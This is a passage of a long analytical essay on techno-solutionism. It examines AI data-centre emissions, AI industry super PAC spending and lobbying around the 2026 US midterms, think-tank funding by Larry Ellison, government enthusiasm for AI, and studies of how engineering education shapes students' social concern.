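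The IEA also estimated the emissions from data centres, which run AI along with most other online services. Data centres used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5% of the world's total, and the agency expected them to use about 945 billion in 2030. Generating their electricity caused about 180 million tonnes of emissions, which the agency thought would rise to between 300 and 500 million by 2035. If the IEA is right about both the savings and the emissions, AI could save roughly three to five times as much as all data centres emit. But companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on decisions that utilities, factories and drivers have yet to make.

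*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a steeper forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, that world demand for data centre capacity will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. It also notes that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable power. This looks like rebound, which some in the industry expect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and efficient model in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that "Jevons paradox strikes again". But rebound cannot explain all of the growth, because companies are also selling AI for tasks that computers could not do before.

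Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a clear example of mitigation deterrence at a conference in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". But governments can limit emissions from AI's electricity use and still let companies build data centres, by requiring them to pay for new clean power to run them, much as Germany charged its electricity customers for the early solar panels.

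## How tech wealth and lobbying carry the belief into policy

Eric Schmidt can invest his own money in AI, but governments decide how much power data centres can use and which rules AI companies must follow. Officials may share his confidence in technology because it has worked before, as with vaccines and solar panels. They may also have heard the case for it mainly from people who sell it. Tech money reaches officials through elections, lobbyists, think tanks and advisers, and a donor can use any of these to get a vote or a contract without changing what an official believes.

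### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that don't have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

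Leading the Future, one of two rival networks that dominated the spending, supports light regulation and a single national AI rulebook that overrides state laws. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that it had received $125 million from Andreessen's venture capital firm, the firm's founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

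Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its parent non-profit has received $40 million from Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, although the gift could free other money for that purpose. The tracking site Citation Needed notes that some critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its own business.

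The journalist Molly White, who runs that site, used federal filings to count $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). That is a lot for a young industry, but less than 1% of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising in these elections. The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods Leading the Future copied, spent $170.5 million.

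More than a quarter of the AI money went into one Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

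The table shows how the candidates fared in that primary and in six other races, using figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a smaller, conservative AI group.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
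| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
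| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won in November |

Leading the Future's record looks much better if every race counts equally. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries by the summer. But super PACs can raise their win rate by spending modest sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks avoided the closest contests, and Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

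These losses do not prove that voters rejected the donors' views on AI. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes sweeping Democratic wins across the country. Most AI-funded Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. The ballot measures on AI data centres are a better guide to voters' views because they concerned the technology itself, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 measures.

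The donors seem to have wanted allies in Congress, whatever those allies believed, and the advertisements are the best evidence of this. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised Trump to some voters and criticised him to others. If the donors had wanted to spread faith in technology, the advertisements would presumably have mentioned technology.

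White argues that much of the crypto industry's influence over Congress came from lawmakers' fear that it would spend against them next. If so, that influence has weakened, since $64 million of crypto money failed to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Some AI donors have lost enthusiasm too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

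### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Lobbyists talk directly to officials for years at a time, so they have a better chance of persuading them than a thirty-second advertisement does. American companies must name their lobbyists and report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet, Facebook's owner Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists, or one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). The campaign group Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by the same six companies in the second quarter.

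The newest AI companies are catching up on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million between them in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), though that is still less than Leading the Future spent on one losing candidate in South Carolina. In the third quarter, Meta led Big Tech with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent almost $6 million together, a record for each, according to the Albanian news site 24 Orë (2026, *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington*).

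Lobbying filings name bills and subjects, but companies do not have to say which side they took. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) lists children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips among the subjects Meta raised in late 2025. Companies usually state their positions elsewhere, and several of the largest have publicly asked for one federal standard instead of many state laws.

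Congress and the White House have responded differently to the request to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Campaign Legal Center points out that AI companies and executives had given millions to Trump's inauguration. But Trump had also promised to beat China in AI, so it is unclear how much the donations influenced the order.

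European figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their yearly lobbying costs. In October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, a third more than two years earlier. The ten biggest spenders accounted for about €49 million. The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members.

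In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the main parts of the EU's AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to sixteen months. The proposal gave the companies much of what they wanted, but the Commission also made it because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

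### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

Lobbyists usually get involved once a bill exists, but a think tank can influence officials earlier, while they are still deciding what the problem is, the stage that worries Morozov most. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle and one of the world's richest people, is the main donor to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy that the former British prime minister set up in 2016. The journalists May Bulman and Peter Geoghegan reported in 2025 that Ellison's foundation had given the institute about $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since promised another $218 million. With this money, the institute grew from about 200 staff to nearly 1,000.

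Days after Labour won the British election of July 2024, the institute published an estimate that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector workers' time. Its researchers had a list of nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for experts to judge one by one, so they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to assess which ones AI could help with. The estimate therefore rests on an AI model's assessments of what AI can do, and nobody had observed civil servants doing the work faster.

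The institute has also urged ministers to introduce digital identity, to link up public data, and to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner objects. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair, who was interviewing him on stage in Dubai, that governments should bring all their data together so that AI could use it, and he described the data of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as valuable but fragmented. Later that month the institute published a plan for a National Data Library, in which it also described Britain's data as fragmented. Oracle sells databases, and since buying Cerner in 2022 it has also sold patient-record systems to NHS hospitals.

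Labour had already promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, so the sequence is less damning than it looks. Blair and Ellison also held these views long before Ellison's gifts. In 2002 Blair's government began a programme to give every NHS patient an electronic record. It cost nearly £10 billion, and a later government began dismantling it in 2011. Blair also pushed through Parliament an identity-card law that his successors repealed. Ellison called for American identity cards after the attacks of September 2001 and offered Oracle's software for the database free of charge.

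Toyama's idea of amplification, which he applied to technology, therefore fits this money too. The money paid for staff to promote more widely what Blair already wanted. It may also have changed his institute's priorities, since current and former staff told Bulman and Geoghegan that its work had moved towards technology, and towards Oracle, as the funding grew. The institute says it keeps its independence over policy. Even if it does, the gifts affect which arguments ministers hear, because nobody has given a comparable sum to a think tank that wants the NHS to hire more nurses before it buys more databases.

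The institute's influence weakened once the public paid attention. In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that people would need a digital identity to prove their right to work in Britain. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 ministers dropped the compulsory part.

### Governments with reasons of their own

Benjamin Pajot, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), argues that governments may also adopt the outlook without anyone paying them to. His *Le solutionnisme technologique* (2025) defines the belief as the assumption that some technology, supplied by some entrepreneur, can solve any problem in society. People who think this way blame social problems on inefficiency, which engineers can correct, more than on unequal power or income, which would call for politics. They also tend to start with a solution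 and then look for a problem, as in Pajot's examples of the internet-connected fridge and the Hyperloop, Elon Musk's proposed train in a near-vacuum tube.

Pajot thinks that Silicon Valley gave the belief its present form, and that several of its leading figures gained access to the state when Trump returned to office in 2025. But he argues that both democratic and authoritarian governments have adopted the belief in their security and health policies, and that it has entered the UN's development goals. He worries that it draws public attention away from remedies that tackle causes, and capital away from proven technologies such as renewable energy.

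The French and Dutch governments both turned to technology without needing a donor to persuade them. In May 2023 the French parliament let the police test software that scans camera footage for suspicious events, in time for the Paris Olympics. An official evaluation found that it was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at recognising abandoned luggage, yet the government still backed a longer trial. The Dutch health minister announced contact-tracing apps before finding out what the tracers needed. A minister who is short of police officers or contact tracers and has to show results soon will be drawn to something a company can deliver in months.

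The claim about the UN is weaker. Governments adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. Several targets call for technology, including one on using it to empower women, but others call for equal pay, social protection and fairer tax and wage policies. The goals treat technology as one means among many, which is close to the modest claim.

Pajot criticizes techno-solutionism but supports some technical remedies. He praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and mentions as plausible a finding that AI helped materials scientists discover 44% more new materials. Two months after his report came out, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had no confidence in the data behind that finding.

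Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 is a good test of his argument because it is a national plan in force, and ministers accepted its 50 recommendations at least in part. Starmer launched it by promising to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan at the government's request. He proposed that each of the government's "missions", such as cutting NHS waiting times, have an AI lead to "identify where AI could be a solution within the mission setting". This is almost exactly Pajot's reversal, in which officials start with the tool and then search for uses.

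But Clifford's sentence ends by asking the AI leads to consider users' needs from the start, and he wanted departments to test tools on a small scale before expanding them. His main reason for the plan was economic. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own data centres and AI companies. A finance minister can want the jobs and taxes that AI companies bring while doubting that AI will shorten hospital queues. The plan fits Pajot's account of how governments look for uses of technology, but much of it is ordinary industrial policy.

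The British government has also tested some of its hopes for AI. In a trial it reported in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade, published a few months later, found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. If results were driving the policy, the second trial should have made ministers more cautious, but they kept expanding AI in government.

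### How AI executives talk about technology

Speeches and essays reach officials and voters without any donation. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He looked for four habits of thought: seeing social questions as technical ones, expecting a single fix, assuming technology is better than other remedies, and having a near-religious faith in it. He called the combination the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine".

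He first labelled individual sentences. For example, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind gets one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for predicting a utopian future. He then gave each text two scores. Adherence is the amount of language for the doctrine minus the amount against it, and balance is the smaller amount as a percentage of the larger. A text with 40 points for the doctrine and 10 against has an adherence of 30 and a balance of 25%, which marks it as one-sided advocacy. A text with 30 points on each side has an adherence of 0 and a balance of 100%, which marks it as evenly divided. Finally, he read selected texts closely to explain the patterns.

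Pérez-Urbina found that Silicon Valley executives' positions ranged from uncritical promotion to a self-aware optimism that he considers benign. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, support for the belief generally rose and the executives' positions moved further apart. Many combined promises of utopia with claims that progress was inevitable. They often admitted a risk just before proposing more technology to address it.

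The study covers only fourteen texts, and one researcher designed the scores. He defines the doctrine as "excessive" trust in technology, which presumes that the doctrine is mistaken. He warns that the scores do not measure private beliefs, and he makes no claim about the texts' effect on the public. The rise after ChatGPT is hard to interpret because the technology had just become much more impressive, which is a good reason for confidence, and the executives also had far more of it to sell.

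The astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker gives a more hostile explanation in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, where he calls the outlook of many tech billionaires an ideology of "technological salvation". He says it reduces every problem to a technical one, is very profitable for its believers, and promises an escape from ordinary limits, including death and moral constraint. Someone who believes that AI and space settlement will save trillions of future people can dismiss present-day objections as trivial.

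Becker's strongest arguments are about physics. Musk presents a city on Mars as insurance against disaster on Earth, but Becker points out that Mars has almost no air, poisonous soil and dangerous radiation. Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argues that people must move into space if their use of energy is to keep growing. But moving into space would only postpone the limit, because at 3% growth a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years. These arguments show that some of the promises are unrealistic, but they don't explain why the billionaires make them, and people can sincerely hold beliefs that they profit from.

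### What the public believes

Polls suggest that money and rhetoric have not spread the belief widely in the United States, at least for AI, the technology that the companies now promote most. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a 2026 Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% opposed AI data centres in their own area. That opposition may partly reflect a dislike of large buildings nearby, since only about a third of respondents in a March 2026 Pew survey cited by Fortune said data centres did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local life.

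Americans have grown more worried about AI while AI companies have spent record sums on lobbying. Public distrust may be leading companies to lobby more, so the two trends don't show that lobbying causes distrust. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links the jump in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 to criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation.

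The public relations firm Edelman reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, where most of the leading companies and their donors are based. Some Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising a technology that their government promotes. Even so, American tech money can hardly explain the difference. Rapidly improving living standards are a more likely reason, which would support Andreessen's and Crawford's view that people trust technology because it has served them well.

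People can also distrust AI and still have faith in other technology. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may still expect better batteries to solve climate change. Most of these polls cover one product at a time, so they measure the general belief poorly.

### Which came first, the belief or the money

The belief is older than the fortunes now spent promoting it. Howard Scott had no fortune when he told the streetcar story in 1921, and Weinberg was running a government laboratory when he proposed technological fixes. Modern founders may also have believed before they were rich, since people who doubt technology are unlikely to start technology companies, and investors tend to fund the confident. The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed technology entrepreneurs for a 2019 study and found that they supported higher taxes on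 the rich but opposed regulation, a combination rare among other wealthy Americans. The researchers concluded that these views came partly from the kind of people who become technology entrepreneurs. Self-interest could easily explain their opposition to regulation, but it alone would not lead rich people to favour higher taxes on themselves.

Money from sincere believers can still do harm. A founder who believes in technology may fund only research that supports that belief, and may see regulation as a mistake when it also costs them money. Pajot and Becker would both expect belief and self-interest to reinforce each other, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell the two motives apart.

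Companies can also get what they want from officials who don't share the belief. Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry with oil and pharmaceutical companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. The oil and pharmaceutical industries have won many favourable laws even though few people admire them. In 2023, only 18% of Americans told Gallup they had a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry. Super PAC advertisements that leave out AI fit the same pattern.

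The donors to the two AI networks disagree, which complicates the picture further. Leading the Future's largest backers include Andreessen, who makes the strong claim. Public First is closer to the modest claim, since it wants law to guide the technology, and the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly called for slower development. If donors were simply paying to promote belief in technology, they probably would not spend so much opposing each other on regulation.

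### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test the effect of election money by checking whether lawmakers who received AI money, or feared it, shifted their votes towards the donors' position more than similar lawmakers whose seats the donors ignored. The comparison would have to start before the money arrived, since super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them. With only 68 seats in 2026, many of them safe, the comparison would detect only a large effect. An anonymous survey of the same lawmakers and their staff could show whether their views on technology had changed or only their votes.

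For think tanks, the most useful comparison would be between the Tony Blair Institute's recommendations before and after 2021 and those of similar organisations without a technology donor. If the others moved towards AI just as quickly, the technology itself probably explains most of the change. Drafts and emails with Ellison's staff would be better evidence, but as a private body the institute does not have to answer freedom of information requests. Ministers do, so their meeting records are a more realistic source.

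Governments' belief in technology is easier to test, because their actions after a remedy fails can be observed. Officials who trust technology because of its results would probably cut back after a bad trial. Officials who depend on a company for jobs or campaign money would probably keep the contract but say little about the failure. True believers would probably ask for a better version of the same tool. France's response to its camera software looks most like true belief, but one case cannot rule out that officials were reluctant to admit a mistake.

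To learn where the founders' belief came from, researchers need evidence from before the founders had wealth or companies to protect. They could ask engineering students what problems technology can solve, ask them again twenty years later, and compare the few who became rich with the many who did not. If both groups were equally confident as students and stayed so, wealth would explain the belief less well than who chooses engineering and what they learn there.

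## What engineering schools teach about technology and society

Engineering schools could spread techno-solutionism by teaching it, or they could attract people who already believe in it. The longest studies of engineering students measured how much they care about public welfare, not whether they believe in techno-solutionism. Someone can care about public welfare and still favor a technological fix, as Weinberg did when he proposed air conditioners in response to the Watts riots. But students who stop asking how machines affect people are more likely to miss a problem that technology can't fix.

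### Concern for the public at four colleges

The best-known study is Erin Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). Cech, a sociologist with a degree in electrical engineering, followed 326 students at MIT, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College, a small engineering school that opened in 2002 to teach the subject differently. She surveyed them every year and again 18 months after they graduated, asking what matters for a successful career and which social aims mattered to them personally.

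The table gives average answers from *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier paper on the same surveys. The paper covers 245 students who started in 2003 and stayed in engineering. Cech repeated the career questions in the third year and the personal ones in the fourth.

| | First year | Third or fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| **Importance to a successful career (1 to 5)** | | |
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
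| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |
| **Personal importance (1 to 4)** | | |
| Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 |
| Being active in my community | 2.87 | 2.68 |
| Promoting racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 |
| Helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 |

Students still rated ethics highly. The largest fall was in understanding how people use machines, which the planners of Peru's laptops and the Dutch contact-tracing app most needed to know. In the 2014 study, the average of the four personal answers fell from 2.94 to 2.74, equivalent to one student in five moving down a step on every question. According to a summary by UNC Charlotte, concern did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs, and the four colleges differed little.

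Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" based on the beliefs that social and political questions fall outside "real" engineering, that technical skills matter more than social ones, and that people succeed through talent and effort alone. Someone who holds the last belief has little reason to ask whether a technology affects people unfairly, because those who do badly seem to have earned it.

To test this, Cech asked students what their programmes valued. In the first year they rated the emphasis on mathematics and science at 3.73 out of 4 and the emphasis on ethical and social issues at 2.81. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year later lost less of their concern.

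Cech calls this relationship causal, but the evidence is weaker than that. She measured students' impressions of their programmes, and students who care about ethics may notice it more in their courses. Her model explained only about 6% of the variation in how much their social concern changed. She did not compare them with students of other subjects, so she could not tell how much of the decline came from studying engineering and how much from four years of growing up and worrying about jobs.

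### A later study that found no decline

Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, repeated part of Cech's survey at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines. Their students averaged 2.97 out of 4 when they started in 2015, almost the same as Cech's students had, and 2.95 when they finished, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

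The students also became less likely to agree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Promoting racial understanding became more important to them, whereas in Cech's study its importance had fallen more than that of any other personal question. Howland and colleagues suggest that the 2016 election and the national debate about race may explain this. If so, events outside the university can change students' attitudes as much as their courses do.

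Only 226 of the 757 students who began the study answered all three surveys. Those who stayed may have cared more about ethics than those who dropped out, but the two groups' first answers did not differ. When students rated seven considerations in engineering work, they put health and safety first every time and, less reassuringly, social considerations last. Together, the two studies show that concern can fall during an engineering degree but does not have to.

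There is also evidence that students with different attitudes to social responsibility choose different engineering fields. In research that Howland and colleagues review, environmental engineering students felt more social responsibility than civil engineering students, who felt more than mechanical engineering students. The gaps were widest among first-year students, so teaching cannot have created them.

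### Measuring the belief itself

In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) measured techno-solutionism by asking computing students and professionals in the United States how far they agreed with four statements. One, "With enough resources, computing technologies can solve any problem", is close to the strong claim. Two said that large datasets or the right techniques can overcome any bias in data, and the last said that computing benefits everyone equally.

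Among the 464 people in the second survey, those who had taken a course in computing ethics scored slightly higher on techno-solutionism than those who had not. They were also more confident that they could act on ethical concerns. The researchers suggest that such courses may present ethical problems as technical puzzles. For instance, a student who has learned several ways to correct a biased dataset may conclude that every bias can be corrected.

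The survey covered people only after any course they had taken, so those who took one may have been more optimistic to begin with. It also included no questions about what the courses contained.

### What exercises leave out

Students can absorb most of the outlook Cech describes without a lecture promoting it. An exercise might give the span of a footbridge, the load and the strength of the steel, and require students to calculate how thick the beam must be. They earn marks for the one right answer. Asking whether people want to cross there, or whether a ferry would be cheaper, uses up time and earns no marks. After several hundred exercises like this, students come to think of a problem as something whose requirements are already fixed.

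Software classes can work the same way. If students are asked to write a program that exchanges codes between nearby phones and warns people within a day, they could produce something like the Dutch app without learning that contact tracers needed help with their records. Some teachers use the example differently, and the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page lists teaching materials on the ethical trade-offs of contact tracing and exposure warnings.

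A separate ethics course can reinforce the same habit. Cech told IEEE Spectrum (*Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*) that a single course "bracketed off" from the technical content may be part of the problem. For many years, most ethics teaching in computer science at the University of Michigan was a two-credit course called "Professionalism" for final-year students, who had already spent three years learning what their department counted as essential. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), a review of computing education, reports an analysis of curricula in which only about 30% of ethics-related subjects were compulsory.

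Students also learn from what their classmates don't talk about. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among those in or just past their final year, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but they thought only 1% of their field felt the same. Students who think few others share a concern have a reason to keep quiet, and that silence can give other students the same impression.

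All of the students attended institutions that taught some AI ethics. But they ranked pay as the most important of six listed considerations in a job, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns as the least important, at 5.0. Of those who had applied to a company whose conduct worried them, only 55% said that learning more about it made them less likely to apply. Some pointed to the job market, and one said they would "take internships from Satan" to avoid homelessness. These answers are better evidence of financial pressure than of faith in technology, and the sample is too small to represent all computing students.

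### Do ethics lessons work?

Many universities now put short ethics lessons inside technical courses, an approach called embedded ethics. At the University of Toronto, more than 10,000 students a year enrol in courses with such lessons, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. Diane Horton and colleagues there found in 2022 that two lessons in an early programming course made students more interested in ethics and more confident about raising it. Their 2023 study found that extra lessons in the same term did not add to this confidence, but that another lesson restored it after it fell between terms. In 2024 they reported signs that the lessons helped students recognise ethical issues on work placements.

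In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues also found a positive effect at Northeastern University, but they think the lessons have become popular faster than the evidence for them has grown. Most of that evidence comes from students' own reports of their interest and confidence, and a confident student may still misjudge a problem. The lessons may also transfer poorly. *Responsible Computing* (McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues, 2022) found that students later remembered and applied mainly the ethics closest to their own identity.

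Michigan has replaced its old course with one that Dexter, Wang and colleagues describe in *Teaching Empathy, Leadership, and Ethics in Computing*. The university planned to require the new course for about 300 students a term from autumn 2026. Students study how Microsoft's Xbox team worked with disabled players on a new controller, how Airbnb's design made racial discrimination easier, and what could go wrong with software that reads drivers' emotions.

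Dexter and colleagues used Padiyath's questions in two pilot classes of about 20 students. Only students' confidence in handling ethical issues rose, and answers to the techno-solutionism questions were too inconsistent in such small groups to analyse. With 300 students a term, the researchers should be able to find out whether the course changes belief in techno-solutionism.

Others want to change the whole degree. Khan, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, propose teaching future AI engineers to design with the people their systems affect. Their evidence is their own written reflections. Povinelli (2026), in *Redefining Engineering*, goes furthest. He argues that lectures and tests themselves teach control over nature, and that engineering education should rest on love and responsibility towards other living things. He wants students to be able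 to refuse a design. That would answer Cech's complaint, but universities would still need a way to check that their graduates can design safe bridges.

### Company money on campus

Companies and rich donors also shape universities through gifts, research contracts and, increasingly, free or discounted AI. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million towards a college of computing named after him. Microsoft gave $10 million to the University of Washington's computer science school, which was named after the company's co-founder Paul Allen. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for an institute on the ethics of AI.

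AI companies now compete to supply whole universities. Fortune (2025) reported that the California State University system had given more than 500,000 students and staff access to ChatGPT. It paid OpenAI about $17 million for the first 18 months. The University of Colorado signed a deal for all its campuses in February 2026, according to CU Boulder. Google has promised American education $1 billion over three years, including AI training, research funding and computing. According to eMarketer's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic bet on classrooms for future AI sales*, the companies expect today's students to become paying customers.

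Selling software to students does not in itself change what they believe. A lecturer can use ChatGPT to show a class how often it is wrong. But a university that gives everyone an AI tool before deciding what it is for has started with the solution instead of the problem, as the Dutch health minister did.

There is better evidence on how funding affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that manufacturer-funded studies reached conclusions favouring the product about a third more often than other studies. In 2022, Douglas Almond and colleagues compared about 1,700 reports from university energy centres. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres less dependent on that funding did not.

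Companies may choose researchers who already agree with them, so the energy comparison does not prove that money changed anyone's mind. Money can still change which views get a research centre. Computing is exposed to the same risk. In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. They did not show that the money had altered the professors' findings.

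Evidence on teaching is much thinner. *The Paradox of Industrial Involvement in Engineering Higher Education* (2024) calls for less industry influence on degrees and blames technology companies for spreading techno-solutionism, but it relies on argument rather than measurements. Companies also give students real projects with real users, which textbook exercises lack. Researchers could test for industry influence by comparing a department's course requirements before and after a large corporate gift with those of similar departments that received none.

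### French students who refused

American engineering could have developed a different relationship with politics. Cech notes that French engineers are deeply involved in running the state, while German engineers often join public debates about technology. The most visible recent revolt against the careers engineering schools prepare students for came from France's *grandes écoles*, selective schools that train many of the country's senior managers and officials.

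In September 2018, students at the École polytechnique and several other elite schools published a manifesto calling for an "ecological awakening", which more than 30,000 students signed. They asked what use it was to cycle to work if their employer was speeding up climate change, and said they would take this into account when choosing jobs. Their group later questioned companies about their environmental promises and pressed schools to teach ecology. The students did not reject engineering, and an employer could win them over by changing its business.

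At their graduation ceremony in spring 2022, eight graduates of AgroParisTech, which trains engineers for farming, food and the environment, urged their classmates to desert the "destructive" jobs the school had trained them for. One of their examples was designing ready meals and then the chemotherapy to treat the illnesses those meals cause. They said that technological innovation and start-ups would save nothing except capitalism. Some had taken up beekeeping or farming, or had joined a campaign against a nuclear waste site. Millions of people watched the video of their speech.

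The speech attacked techno-solutionism more directly than the manifesto had. It drew the obvious reply that cutting emissions takes engineers, and that someone less careful might fill the jobs they refused. Some of Abdalla's respondents used the second argument to justify working for companies they disliked. That argument is weaker where skilled engineers are scarce than where many people can do the job equally well.

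French schools had begun to change before the speech. The INSA group of engineering schools was working with the Shift Project, a think tank on climate and energy, to add both subjects to its degrees. In February 2022 a group led by the climate scientist Jean Jouzel advised the government to teach every student about the ecological transition. The government later asked universities to do this for all undergraduates from 2025, and the body that accredits French engineering degrees has strengthened its own requirements.

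In January 2022 the oil company TotalEnergies dropped its plan for a research centre on the École polytechnique campus after students and alumni campaigned against it.

The effects of these changes are harder to measure than the changes themselves. A school can meet the new requirement with about thirty hours of climate lectures and leave its other exercises unchanged, which would repeat the problem with the separate ethics course. Still, the French case shows that technical training need not produce people who trust technology to solve everything, since the eight graduates had passed the same exams as their classmates.

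### Why engineers start with defined problems

Engineering teachers have a good defence of the footbridge exercise. Someone who can't work out whether a beam will hold can't judge whether the town should build a bridge, a ferry or nothing. Critics of technology need the same skills, for example to see that Commoner's sewage pipelines could not have replaced artificial fertiliser. Engineers also have a duty to the public to calculate correctly, because people can die when beams fail.

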